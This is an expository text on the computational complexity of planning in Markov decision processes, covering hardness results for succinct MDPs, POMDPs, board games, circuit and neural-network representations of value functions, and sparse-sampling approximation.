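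Succinctly described problems can be hard even if the agent has no choices. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (1997), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, construct a problem with one action and two steps. The first step sets n true-or-false variables at random, and the second leads to the goal if the variables make a given formula true. Deciding whether the probability of reaching the goal is at least 1/2 therefore means deciding whether at least half of the 2^n settings make the formula true. That question is complete for PP, a class of problems about majorities that contains NP and lies inside PSPACE.

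### A formula as a game

A quantified Boolean formula is a true-or-false statement about variables that are introduced by "there is" or "for every". Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so anyone who can translate them into succinct MDPs has proved that finding V*(s) is PSPACE-hard. Take this formula:

There is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

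The translation treats the formula as a game in which the variables get their values from left to right:

1. A state records whether each variable is true, false or not yet set, which takes two bits per variable. In the starting state, no variable is set.
2. The agent chooses the value of each "there is" variable. A fair coin chooses the value of each "for every" variable.
3. The reward is 0 until every variable has a value. The agent then gets a reward of 1 if the part in parentheses is true and 0 otherwise. There is no discount.

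Backward induction starts with the agent's last choice, x₃:

| x₁ | x₂ | Best choice of x₃ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 1 |
| True | False | True | 1 |
| False | True | False | 1 |
| False | False | Either one fails | 0 |

If the agent makes x₁ true, it can win however the coin lands, so this choice is worth 1. Making x₁ false is worth the average of 1 and 0, or 1/2. The starting state therefore has value 1, and the formula is true.

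The same reasoning works for every formula. An agent can have an expected reward of 1 only if it wins after every sequence of coin tosses, which means it has a good reply to every value of the "for every" variables. So V* is 1 at the start exactly when the formula is true, and a fast method for deciding whether V*(s) ≥ 1 could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

The order of the choices matters because if the agent had to choose x₃ before the coin set x₂, it could only guess, and the starting state would be worth 1/2. The proof also needs both kinds of quantifier. If all the variables are "there is" variables, for example, the problem is only NP-complete, because a winning list of values is a short certificate.

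Computing the reward in this game takes only one pass through the formula. The rules are about as long as the formula, so V* has a short description. But with 300 variables the game can reach about 2^301 states, and every known method for finding the value of the starting state takes exponential time in the worst case.

This construction depends on exact values. If the formula is false and the game has k coin tosses, the agent may lose after only one of the 2^k sequences, so V* can be as high as 1 − 2^−k. When k is 150, an estimate with an error of one in a million would be too coarse to separate that value from 1. Replacing the coin with an opponent who wants the agent to lose would remove the problem, because every value would be 0 or 1.

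### Games that last exponentially long

A similar game shows why the problem becomes EXPTIME-hard when the number of steps has no limit. A computation that runs for 2^n steps can be written as a grid. Each row holds the computer's memory at one moment, and each symbol depends on only three symbols in the row above.

The agent begins by claiming that a particular cell in the last row contains the answer "yes". To justify this, it names the three symbols above that cell. If they wouldn't produce the claimed symbol, the agent loses. Otherwise the environment picks one of the three at random, and the agent must justify that symbol the same way. When the game reaches the top row, the environment compares the latest claim with the computation's input and gives a reward of 1 if they match.

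If the computation's answer is "yes", the agent can tell the truth throughout and always win. If the answer is "no", the agent's claim is false, and at least one of the three symbols it names is also false, so some sequence of random picks leads through false claims to the top row, where the environment detects the mismatch. The starting state therefore has a value of 1 exactly when the answer is "yes".

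The grid has exponentially many cells, but a state of the game contains only one cell's position and the symbols claimed there. A row number up to 2^n takes about n bits. The model is therefore small, even though the value of its starting state depends on an exponentially long computation.

### Hidden states

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives clues about the state but may not see it directly. Its best action can depend on its full history of actions and clues. With two actions and two possible clues per step, there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps.

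Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the threshold question is PSPACE-complete for such problems, even if the input lists every state and the horizon is no longer than the list. If the agent receives no clues, the problem is NP-complete. The blind agent's problem is easier because its plan is just a sequence of actions, which someone can check by updating the probability of each state at every step.

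The formula game can be written as a POMDP with few states. The formula above has three clauses, the parts joined by "and". The environment picks one clause at random, and the state records only that clause, which variable comes next, how the last coin landed and whether the clause is already true. The agent sees the coin tosses but not which clause was picked, so it can be certain of winning only by making every clause true. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs fewer than 200,000 states, whereas the game with a visible state has about 2^101.

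Extra information about the state doesn't necessarily make a POMDP easier to solve. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a POMDP can remain PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state half the time. The agent might still never see the state before the end, and a perfect agent must do well in that case too. If the agent always sees the state, the problem is back in P.

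With an infinite horizon, the threshold question for POMDPs can be undecidable, which means that no program answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits Madani and colleagues with proving this in 1999 for all the main ways of adding up rewards. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* connects the difficulty to the length of plans. Without a known limit on the length of a successful plan, a search that has found nothing so far may still succeed later.

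In the discounted case, comparing V*(s) with an exact threshold θ is undecidable. A program can still approximate V*(s) by ignoring distant rewards, but if the value is extremely close to θ, the program may never determine which is larger. AIXI has the same problem with ties.

*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) proved that when a succinct model also has hidden states, deciding whether some plan is certain to succeed is complete for doubly exponential time. In doubly exponential time, the exponent itself grows exponentially.

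### Seeing a few steps ahead

Giving an agent extra information can make its values harder to compute, just as hiding information does. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn the results of chance events before they act. A driver with live traffic data is in roughly this position. An agent with one-step look-ahead sees which state each action would lead to. With two-step look-ahead, it also sees where each sequence of two actions would lead.

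For example, suppose action A leads to a prize of 10 or to nothing, with equal probability, and action B always leads to a prize of 4. An ordinary agent picks A and gets 5 on average. An agent with one-step look-ahead takes A when it sees the 10 coming and B otherwise, so it gets 7 on average.

Pla and colleagues prove that one-step look-ahead keeps the problem in P, provided that the input lists every state. With 100 states and 20 actions, the agent could see 100^20 different combinations of next states, but the algorithm needs only one number for each original state. It sorts the possible pairs of action and next state from best to worst and calculates the probability that each pair is the best one available. These probabilities are enough to write the problem as a linear program solvable in polynomial time.

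With two or more steps of look-ahead, the problem is NP-hard. In the proof, an agent at the starting state can wait or go. If it goes, it chooses one of a group of k options, each with a random prize. Two-step look-ahead shows the agent which options are in the group, and waiting replaces the group with a new one. The agent sees the prizes only after it goes, so a group is worth the expected value of its largest prize. To know how long to wait, the agent must know how good the best possible group is, and finding the best group of k random prizes is NP-hard.

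The two cases have the same environment and reward and differ only in what the agent sees in advance. Pla and colleagues compare this to a well-known jump in difficulty in logic, where formulas with two variables per clause are easy to solve but solving those with three is NP-hard. Their proof needs a discount factor γ close to 1 and doesn't work if γ is below 0.5. They leave open whether a fast algorithm could find approximate values.

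### Chess, checkers and Go

A board game is a succinct model, because a short set of rules covers an enormous number of positions. On the opponent's turns, the Bellman equation takes the minimum over the possible moves instead of the average. Since ordinary chess has a fixed board, complexity theorists study versions played on an n×n board, with more pieces as n grows.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in n×n chess is EXPTIME-complete. The Chess Variant Pages' *Complexity of Large Variants* lists the same result for n×n checkers, which J. M. Robson proved in the 1980s. An earlier paper, dated to 1978 by the Chessprogramming wiki's *Aviezri Fraenkel*, had shown that n×n checkers is PSPACE-hard.

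These results depend on the rules for draws. In ordinary chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The proof for n×n chess leaves this rule out, so a game can last exponentially many moves. With the rule, a game's length is at most polynomial in n because only so many captures and pawn moves are possible, and the recursive search then puts the problem in PSPACE. Checkers also drops to PSPACE under a draw rule that limits games to polynomial length.

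In Go, the rule about repeated positions affects what has been proved. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that n×n Go is PSPACE-hard. Robson later proved that it is EXPTIME-complete under the basic ko rule, which forbids a move that would restore the position just before the opponent's last move. Some rule sets forbid recreating any earlier position. Under those rules, a state must include the whole history of the game, and Robson's proof doesn't apply.

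A game can have a huge number of positions and still be easy to play perfectly. Aviezri Fraenkel's example is Nim. Players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Even moderately large games of Nim have more possible moves than chess, but there is a simple way to play perfectly. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win. With heaps of 3, 5 and 6, or 011, 101 and 110, every column contains two 1s, so the player to move loses. Nim, like the corridor, has a shortcut from the rules to the values, but the proof about n×n chess shows that no shortcut works quickly for all n×n chess positions.

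If every position were listed, chess could be solved in time polynomial in the length of the list. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for computing the values of listed games that have both an opponent and chance events. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, call this a major long-standing open problem. They also show that when both players move at the same time, comparing a value with an exact threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a number defined by a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications is positive. Such a number can have exponentially many digits.

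### What is proved and what is assumed

The EXPTIME results don't depend on any unproved assumption, because P and EXPTIME provably differ. The proof resembles the one about AIXI. Let D be a program that reads the text of any program p, runs p on that text for up to 2^|p| steps, and then gives the opposite answer. D takes exponential time. Suppose a polynomial-time program q always gave the same answers as D. Adding enough useless lines to q would make 2^|q| larger than its running time. D would then run the padded q to the end and give the opposite answer, so the two programs would disagree after all.

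This rules out fast algorithms for succinct models without a step limit, and for n×n chess, checkers and Go under the rules described above. The results about NP and PSPACE are weaker. In *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) call problems that are complete for these classes "probably intractable" and EXPTIME-complete ones "provably intractable". If P equaled PSPACE, the formula game and POMDPs with short horizons would have fast solutions. Since PSPACE contains NP, a proof that P ≠ NP would also rule out P = PSPACE.

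P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported that on November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is a version of P ≠ NP for calculations made up of additions and multiplications. The proofs show that some polynomials with short definitions have no efficient calculation of this kind, but they don't settle the question for computer programs in general. Aaronson responded that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

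A proof that P equals NP would be a much greater surprise, and it might not make any values easier to find in practice. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) notes that such a proof wouldn't necessarily come with an algorithm fast enough to use. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but it would be far too slow to run with 300 variables.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

All of these theorems are about the hardest problems in families where problem size grows without limit. They don't apply directly to 8×8 chess, which has a fixed number of positions. In principle, a program could store the value of every position and look up any of them in a fixed amount of time.

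*Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, uses the theorem about n×n chess as evidence that ordinary chess will always contain a large core of tactics that resist simple analysis. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because the proof needs large boards with positions built to imitate a computation. These positions may look nothing like the ones players reach.

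A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often hard states come up or how well a simple rule would do on the others. In the formula game, for example, the starting state is hard if the formula is hard, but once the agent has set all but a few of the variables, a short search finds the value. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that people expected from P = NP, while the codes that protect data remain unbroken.

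Exponential growth can also start slowly. An EXPTIME-hardness proof guarantees only that the running time grows like 2^(n^c), where n is the input length and c is a positive constant that can be small. If c were 0.1, an input of 10,000 bits would give 2^2.5, or about six steps. The growth would eventually overtake every polynomial, but only for inputs far larger than anyone would use.

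## Proofs about storing the answers

The hardness proofs leave open whether someone with unlimited time to prepare could build a small circuit that gives V*(s) quickly for every s. The halting question that Liberatore mentions is an extreme example of a hard problem with a short answer. Allender, Arora and colleagues give a more ordinary example in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*. It is NP-hard to find a three-coloring of a network's points in which no two linked points match, but such a coloring, if one exists, is a short list of colors.

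### Preparing a circuit in advance

The class P/poly contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. The circuits only have to exist, and there may be no practical way to find them. Every problem in P is in P/poly, and so are some undecidable problems. For example, suppose the input is a row of n ones, and the question is whether the nth computer program ever halts. There is only one input of each length, so each circuit needs to contain only one correct bit.

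The hardness proof for the formula game implies little about storage, for a similar reason. The formula was part of that game's rules, and the proof was about the value of the starting state. Someone with unlimited time could work out that one number for each formula and write it down. A proof about storage needs a single MDP with a huge number of states, each containing a different hard question. Both Liberatore and Allender et al. do this by putting the question into the state instead of the rules.

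### A prover and a verifier

Allender and colleagues start with a conversation between a verifier and a prover. The verifier can flip coins and must finish in polynomial time. The prover has unlimited computing power and tries to convince the verifier that the answer to a question is "yes". If the question is whether a network has a three-coloring, for example, the verifier could pick a random link and ask for the colors at both ends. The rules must ensure that the prover can make the verifier accept if the answer is "yes", and that the verifier almost certainly rejects if it is "no", whatever the prover does.

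Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has a conversation of this kind. In the formula game, a false formula could still give the agent a value of 1 − 2^−k. They fixed this weakness by turning the formula into polynomials and replacing the coin tosses with random numbers from a large range. If the formula is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if there are a billion numbers to choose from, a wrong polynomial of degree 3 matches the right one at a random point with a probability of at most three in a billion. If the two don't match there, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. The verifier can check the last claim without help.

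Allender and colleagues turn the conversation into an MDP:

- The state records everything about the verifier's computation, including the contents of its memory. The starting state contains the question.
- The agent plays the prover and has two actions, which send a 0 or a 1. When the verifier is tossing a coin or calculating, both actions have the same effect.
- The only reward comes when the verifier accepts. The reward is scaled so that an accepted conversation is worth 1 in total.

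The environment model is simple. Each action has at most two possible outcomes, and each bit of the next state depends on only a fixed number of bits in the current state. One bit of the state shows whether the verifier has accepted. The reward is a multiple of that bit, so it is a linear function of the state.

The value of a starting state is the probability that the verifier accepts when the prover plays perfectly. This is 1 if the answer to the question is "yes" and almost 0 if it is "no". A single MDP covers every question of a given length.

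Suppose that a small circuit could play this game well. Someone could then test a claim by putting the circuit in the prover's place and simulating the verifier to see whether it accepts. Even a circuit that earns only 1% of the optimum would be good enough. The verifier would accept a true claim in 1% of conversations, so the chance that 1,000 conversations all fail is about 0.00004. If a false claim gets through once in a billion conversations, the chance that it gets through at least once in 1,000 is no more than one in a million.

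The simulation uses random coin tosses, but a fixed list of tosses can replace them. With enough repetitions, the chance of an error on any one question of length n falls below 2^−n. There are only 2^n such questions, so at least one list of tosses gives the right answer to all of them. The list, the simulated verifier and the circuit would then form one polynomial-size circuit that answers every question of that length.

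If PSPACE is not in P/poly, this isn't possible for every problem in PSPACE. Allender and colleagues conclude that, for infinitely many n, no polynomial-size circuit gives a policy that earns even a polynomial fraction of the optimum, such as 1/n². This applies to neural networks and other standard ways of representing a policy, because circuits can simulate them.

Allender and colleagues note that for some problems, every small policy does badly on a non-negligible fraction of the states. Under a stronger assumption, they also rule out small policies that earn even an exponentially small fraction of the optimum.

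### From policies to values

The theorem is about policies, but one step of look-ahead extends it to V*. Suppose there were a small circuit for V*. In any state, an agent could list the possible next states for each action, compute their values with the circuit, and choose the action with the higher average. With two actions and at most two outcomes each, this takes four copies of the circuit and a little arithmetic. The result would be a small circuit for an optimal policy, which the theorem rules out.

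A more direct argument uses the values of the starting states. Each of these is either 1 or nearly 0, so a circuit for V* would be enough by itself to answer the original questions, even if its values were off by as much as 0.4.

### A formula drawn at random

Liberatore independently proved a similar theorem with an MDP that is easier to describe. For n variables, the agent first draws, one at a time, 3 × (2n)³ random literals (variables or their negations). Each group of three literals forms a clause of a formula. The agent then declares the formula "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and n coin tosses set the variables to true or false.

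Declaring "unsatisfiable" gives a reward of 2, however the coins land. Declaring "satisfiable" gives 2^(n+1) if the coins make the formula true and 1 if they don't. Three variables, for example, can be set in eight ways. If exactly one of these makes the formula true, declaring "satisfiable" gives 1/8 × 16 + 7/8 × 1 = 2.875 on average. If none does, it gives only 1. The best policy therefore declares "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Once the formula is complete, V* is 2 if the formula is unsatisfiable and more than 2 otherwise.

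The rules depend only on n, because the formula is part of the state. A small circuit for either the optimal policy or V* would decide the satisfiability of every such formula with n variables, so NP would be in P/poly. Most complexity theorists think this is very unlikely. Karp and Lipton showed that if NP were in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a series of classes that extend NP by allowing more alternations between "there is" and "for every". Liberatore's theorem also covers any other polynomial-size data structure that gives the best action in polynomial time.

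However, this theorem covers only exactly optimal policies. An agent that always declares "satisfiable" earns at least half of the optimum for every formula. From the starting state, always declaring "unsatisfiable" is nearly optimal, because a random formula with so many clauses is almost never satisfiable. With three variables and 216 clauses, the chance that it is satisfiable is less than one in 100 billion. Liberatore acknowledges that the theorem by Allender and colleagues is stronger, because it covers approximately optimal policies and needs a weaker assumption.

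Liberatore gives a second proof. If every succinct MDP had a small optimal policy, one could answer the threshold question by guessing that policy and calculating its expected reward. This calculation is PP-complete, so the threshold question would be in NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP machine could solve if it could get answers to PP questions in a single step. But the threshold question is PSPACE-hard, even for polynomially many steps, so all of PSPACE would lie inside NP^PP, which is probably false.

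### What the assumptions are needed for

PSPACE contains NP, so "PSPACE is not in P/poly" is a safer assumption than "NP is not in P/poly". The proof that P and EXPTIME differ can't replace either assumption. It rules out each fast program by running it on its own text, but a family of circuits can have a different design for every input length and may not come from any program.

Liberatore also shows that if P equaled PSPACE, a fast algorithm could find the value of any state when the number of steps is polynomial. That algorithm would give small circuits for the values, and one-step look-ahead would then give small optimal policies, which may use the history of past states. An unconditional proof that some of these MDPs have no small optimal policy would therefore also prove that P ≠ PSPACE.

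A result of this kind no longer needs an assumption for circuits that can only add and multiply numbers. In November 2026, Root.cz reported proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about such circuits. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the proof from Anthropic shows that these circuits can't compute the permanent of a matrix in a polynomial number of steps. The permanent of a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc, while that of a 13×13 matrix is a sum of more than six billion products.

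A simple MDP has the permanent as its value function, apart from a constant factor. The state contains the matrix, and the only action picks a random column for each row in turn. The final reward is the product of the numbers picked if all the columns are different, and 0 otherwise. In the 2×2 case, two of the four equally likely outcomes give rewards of ad and bc, and the other two give 0, so the value is (ad + bc)/4. For larger matrices, no polynomial-size circuit that uses only additions and multiplications computes this value function. This result doesn't cover ordinary circuits, because they can also work with the individual digits of the numbers.

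### Small policies with large value functions

The agent in the matrix example has only one action, so its optimal policy is trivial even though V* is hard to compute. Liberatore uses a similar MDP with formulas, much like the one-action problem of Goldsmith and colleagues. The value of its starting state is the fraction of variable settings that make the formula true. If the formula is part of the state, a small circuit for V* would have to count the satisfying settings of every formula of a given length. Such circuits would put PP, and therefore NP, in P/poly.

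Conversely, one-step look-ahead turns a small value function into a small policy, but only if each action has few possible outcomes, or at least outcomes that a fast algorithm can list. If one action tossed 300 coins at once, an agent would have to average 2^300 values to compute the action's value. Even a very small circuit for V* might then not help the agent choose an action.

Liberatore also compares policies and value functions by how hard it is to decide whether a good solution of limited size exists. For policies, this problem is NP^PP-complete. For value functions, when each action has few outcomes, it is only complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because a claimed value function is easier to check. If these classes differ, as seems likely, some small policies have value functions that no small circuit can represent.

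This matters for programs that store a value function and derive their actions from it, as value iteration does. With limited memory, such a program might miss a good policy that would have fit in memory on its own.

### Parity and circuits of constant depth

Zhu and colleagues avoid unproved assumptions by considering only circuits of constant depth. In their parity MDP, a state is a string of n bits. An action names two positions and flips the bits there, or leaves the string unchanged if it names the same position twice. The agent has n steps and gets a reward of 1 for every step that begins with all the bits at 0. For n = 4, the values at the start are:

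| Number of 1s | Example | States of this kind | Actions needed to reach 0000 | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0110 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0100 | 8 | Impossible | 0 |

For example, from 0110 the agent flips both 1s in the first step and collects a reward in each of the other three steps. An action changes the number of 1s by two or not at all, so an odd number of 1s stays odd.

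Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute both the reward and the environment model, but they cannot compute V*. V* is positive exactly when the number of 1s is even, so circuits that computed V* could also compute parity, and Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that circuits of this kind cannot compute parity.

The reason is easiest to see in a circuit with one layer of AND gates that feed into an OR gate. Each AND gate has to check every bit, because flipping an unchecked bit would change the parity without changing the gate's output. The circuit therefore needs one AND gate for each string with an even number of 1s, which is 8 gates for 4 bits and 2^299 for 300 bits. With a few more layers, a circuit can split the 300 bits into 18 blocks, find the parity of each block and combine the results, using only about 1.1 million AND gates. The number still grows exponentially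 for any fixed depth, but much more slowly.

An ordinary loop can compute this value function quickly, as it can parity. The loop counts the 1s and returns n − k/2 if the count k is even and 0 otherwise, which takes about 300 steps for 300 bits. The function also has a short description and small circuits whose depth grows slowly with n. It is therefore hard only for circuits of constant depth.

### Counting wrong bits

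Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a broader family, which they call majority MDPs. The state contains n bits and a pointer to one of them. The agent can either flip the bit at the pointer or advance the pointer. It gets a reward of 1 at each step where the bits match a target string and the pointer has reached the end.

Suppose n is 3, the target is 111 and the bits are 010. The agent has seven steps. It needs three to move the pointer to the end and two to correct the wrong bits, so it earns a reward on the remaining two. In general, the value at the start is n + 1 minus the number of wrong bits.

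The optimal policy only has to check whether the bit at the pointer is wrong, but V* depends on how many bits are wrong in total. A circuit for V* could therefore be used to compute whether more than half of the bits are wrong, which is the majority function. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can't compute that either. The theorem holds for every target string and every order in which the pointer can visit the bits. It also holds with high probability if flips only work when the bits satisfy a randomly chosen condition.

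This is still not much of an obstacle for a neural network. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) points out that networks with a fixed number of layers can compute the majority function. A neuron adds up its inputs, so even a single neuron can compute the values at the start of the basic version by subtracting one for each wrong bit.

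### Satisfiability and circuit evaluation

Feng and Zhong construct MDPs that are hard for these networks too. In the 3-SAT MDP, the state contains a formula with three literals per clause. The agent can give up at the first step and receive 0.5 at the end. If it continues, it sets the variables one by one and receives 1 if its assignment satisfies the formula. The value of the starting state is therefore 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0.5 if it isn't. An optimal agent must also know which is true before its first action, so both V* and the optimal policy are NP-complete to compute.

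In the circuit-value MDP, the state contains a circuit with n gates and a record of the gates' outputs, which are all unknown at first. An action names a gate, and the environment computes its output if the gate's inputs are already known. The agent succeeds if the circuit's final output is 1. Suppose gate 1 always gives 1, gate 2 always gives 0, gate 3 is the OR of gates 1 and 2, and gate 4 negates gate 3's output. The agent can go through the gates in order and will find that the final output is 0. It doesn't need to know this in advance, but the value of the starting state depends on it.

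The results for the parity and majority MDPs fit into the same table, which describes the value function at the start of each problem:

| MDP | Model | Optimal policy | V* | Are there small circuits of any depth for V*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Constant depth | Constant depth | Needs more than constant depth | Yes |
| Majority, basic version | Constant depth | Constant depth | Needs more than constant depth | Yes |
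| Circuit-value | Constant depth | Constant depth | P-complete | Yes |
| 3-SAT | Constant depth | NP-complete | NP-complete | No, if NP is not in P/poly |

"Constant depth" means that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size are enough. In the circuit-value MDP, a larger circuit can evaluate the n gates one after another, so V* has polynomial-size circuits. These circuits probably can't be shallow, because a P-complete problem probably can't be solved quickly in parallel. In the 3-SAT MDP, V* probably has no polynomial-size circuits, even deep ones.

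Feng and Zhong also prove that neural networks can't represent V* in either MDP if the number of layers is fixed, the width is polynomial, and each number inside the network has only about log n bits. The proof assumes that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can't solve every problem in P. For the 3-SAT MDP, it assumes that they can't solve every problem in NP. The limit applies only if the same number of layers must work for problems of every size. A network whose depth grows with the circuit could evaluate the gates in order.

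Feng and Zhong suggest that the model is generally the easiest to represent, followed by the optimal policy and then the value function. Ranking the policy as easier than the value function is well founded if "value function" means Q*, because an agent that has Q* only needs to pick the action with the highest value. Ranking the model as easier than the policy has clear exceptions, such as a complicated environment in which every reward is 0. Feng and Zhong acknowledge this example but consider such cases atypical. Both they and Zhu and colleagues also tested the ranking on simulated robots.

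### Value functions with exponentially many pieces

Value functions can also be complicated when the state is a single number. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dong, Luo and colleagues construct an MDP whose states are the numbers between 0 and 1. For each action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of the current state, with at most three pieces. Yet the optimal policy has exponentially many pieces, and V* and Q* are fractals with no definite slope at any point.

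A simpler example without choices shows how the pieces multiply. At each step, the environment doubles the state and drops the whole-number part, so 0.625 becomes 0.25 and then 0.5. The reward is 1 if the state is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and three steps, the value of 0.625 is 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81.

In binary, 0.625 is 0.101, and each doubling moves the digits one place to the left. The rewards therefore match the digits 1, 0 and 1. Every combination of digits gives a separate piece of the graph, so there are 8 pieces after three steps and about a quadrillion after 50.

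A neural network with the usual piecewise linear units also has a graph made of straight pieces. With a fixed number of layers, the number of pieces grows only polynomially with the network's width, so the network must be exponentially wide to match a value function like this one. Dong and colleagues conclude that polynomial-size networks for Q* or the policy achieve less than the optimal return in their MDP. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so counting pieces doesn't rule out a network with a few extra layers for each step. An agent that has learned the environment model can avoid the problem by applying the same three-piece function repeatedly.

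## Proofs about approximation

The value function in the doubling example has about a quadrillion pieces after 50 steps, but with γ = 0.9, the fiftieth reward counts for 0.6% as much as the first. Ignoring every reward after the twentieth reduces this to about a million pieces, with an error of at most 12% of the largest possible value.

### How far ahead to look

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. The rewards after the first H steps can add up to at most γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1 − γ), and all the rewards together to at most 1/(1 − γ). The later rewards therefore make up at most a γ^H share of the largest possible value. For an accuracy of 1%, γ^H must be about 0.01, so H is log 0.01 / log γ. With two actions, this gives search trees of the following sizes:

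| γ | Steps needed for 1% accuracy | Paths if each action has one outcome | Paths if each action has two possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 44 | 2^44, or 2 × 10^13 | 4^44, or 3 × 10^26 |
| 0.99 | About 458 | 2^458, or 7 × 10^137 | 4^458, or 6 × 10^275 |

A computer that follows a billion paths per second would take about five hours to finish the smallest of these trees and could never finish the others. Halving the error takes about 7 more steps at γ = 0.9 and about 69 more at γ = 0.99.

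The 1% is a share of the largest possible value, which can be much more than V*(s). At the far end of a corridor with a thousand cells, V* is 0.9^999, or about 2 × 10^−46. An estimate of 0 is well within the 1% there, but it gives the agent no reason to go right.

Discounting can also make a hard problem easy to approximate. In the formula game with 300 variables and γ = 0.9, comparing the starting value with an exact threshold is as hard as before, but 0 is a very close approximation because the only reward is 300 moves away. To avoid this, Allender and colleagues scale up the final reward to cancel the discounting in their theorem, which rules out even roughly optimal small policies.

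### Sparse sampling

A tree can also be too wide to search, for example if one action tosses 300 coins at once. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a random sample of the outcomes is enough. Their algorithm uses a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state:

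1. From the current state, simulate each action C times.
2. Estimate the value of every sampled state by the same method, with one step fewer to go. After H steps, use 0 as the estimate.
3. For each action, average the C estimates, multiply by γ and add the reward. The largest result is the estimate of V*(s).

With k actions, this takes on the order of (kC)^H simulator calls, however many states there are. C doesn't depend on the number of states for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country. Each step back toward the root multiplies the errors from deeper levels by γ, so if sampling adds an error of at most λ at each level, the total from sampling stays below λ/(1 − γ).

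For a fixed γ, error and range of rewards, C and H are constants. Sparse sampling then approximates V*(s) in polynomial time for any succinct model, because simulating one step takes polynomial time.

The constants can be enormous, though. Suppose γ is 0.9, there are two actions, and the agent may lose at most 1 out of a possible 10. The formulas that Kearns and colleagues use in their proof then give a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action, or roughly 10^872 calls in total. A problem with 300 variables has only about 2 × 10^90 states, so going through all of them would take far less computation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the computation needed for dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, grows in proportion to the number of states but only polynomially with the horizon, whereas the computation needed for sparse sampling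 doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon.

Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels reduces the running time to about its square root, and merging repeated states can shrink the tree further. A program can also replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimates from a stored value function. If those estimates are off by at most 1, a ten-step search with γ = 0.9 reduces the effect of their errors at the root to at most 0.35.

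No algorithm that relies only on a simulator can avoid making exponentially many calls in general. Consider a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf and no reward elsewhere. The simulator returns only zeros until the algorithm tries that leaf, so finding it takes on the order of 2^H calls. Yet the reward has a very short description, because H left-or-right choices specify the leaf, and an algorithm given that description could determine every value without searching.

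For a fixed γ, this lower bound is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, because a smaller error requires only a slightly deeper tree. The running time of sparse sampling grows faster, roughly as (1/ε)^(log 1/ε), and Kearns and colleagues left open whether a polynomial algorithm exists. *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations* (Beck, Jentzen and colleagues, 2023) gives one for problems with a fixed number of actions and a γ that stays well below 1. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate and adds a series of corrections. The finer corrections take a lot of computation to simulate, but they are small, so a few samples of each are enough. *Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Meunier, Reisinger and Zhang, 2025) proves a polynomial bound that doesn't depend on the number of actions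 either, for agents that get a bonus for acting randomly.

An algorithm with a polynomial bound can still be impractical. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) notes that two earlier planners with such bounds, TrailBlazer and SmoothCruiser, need a very large number of recursive calls even for small problems.

### What an error costs the agent

Suppose an agent has estimates of Q* that are off by at most ε, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. The best action may look worse than it is by ε, and another action may look better by ε, so the agent's choice can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε. It can make a mistake of this size at every step. With discounting, the losses add up to at most

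2ε + γ · 2ε + γ² · 2ε + … = 2ε/(1 − γ)

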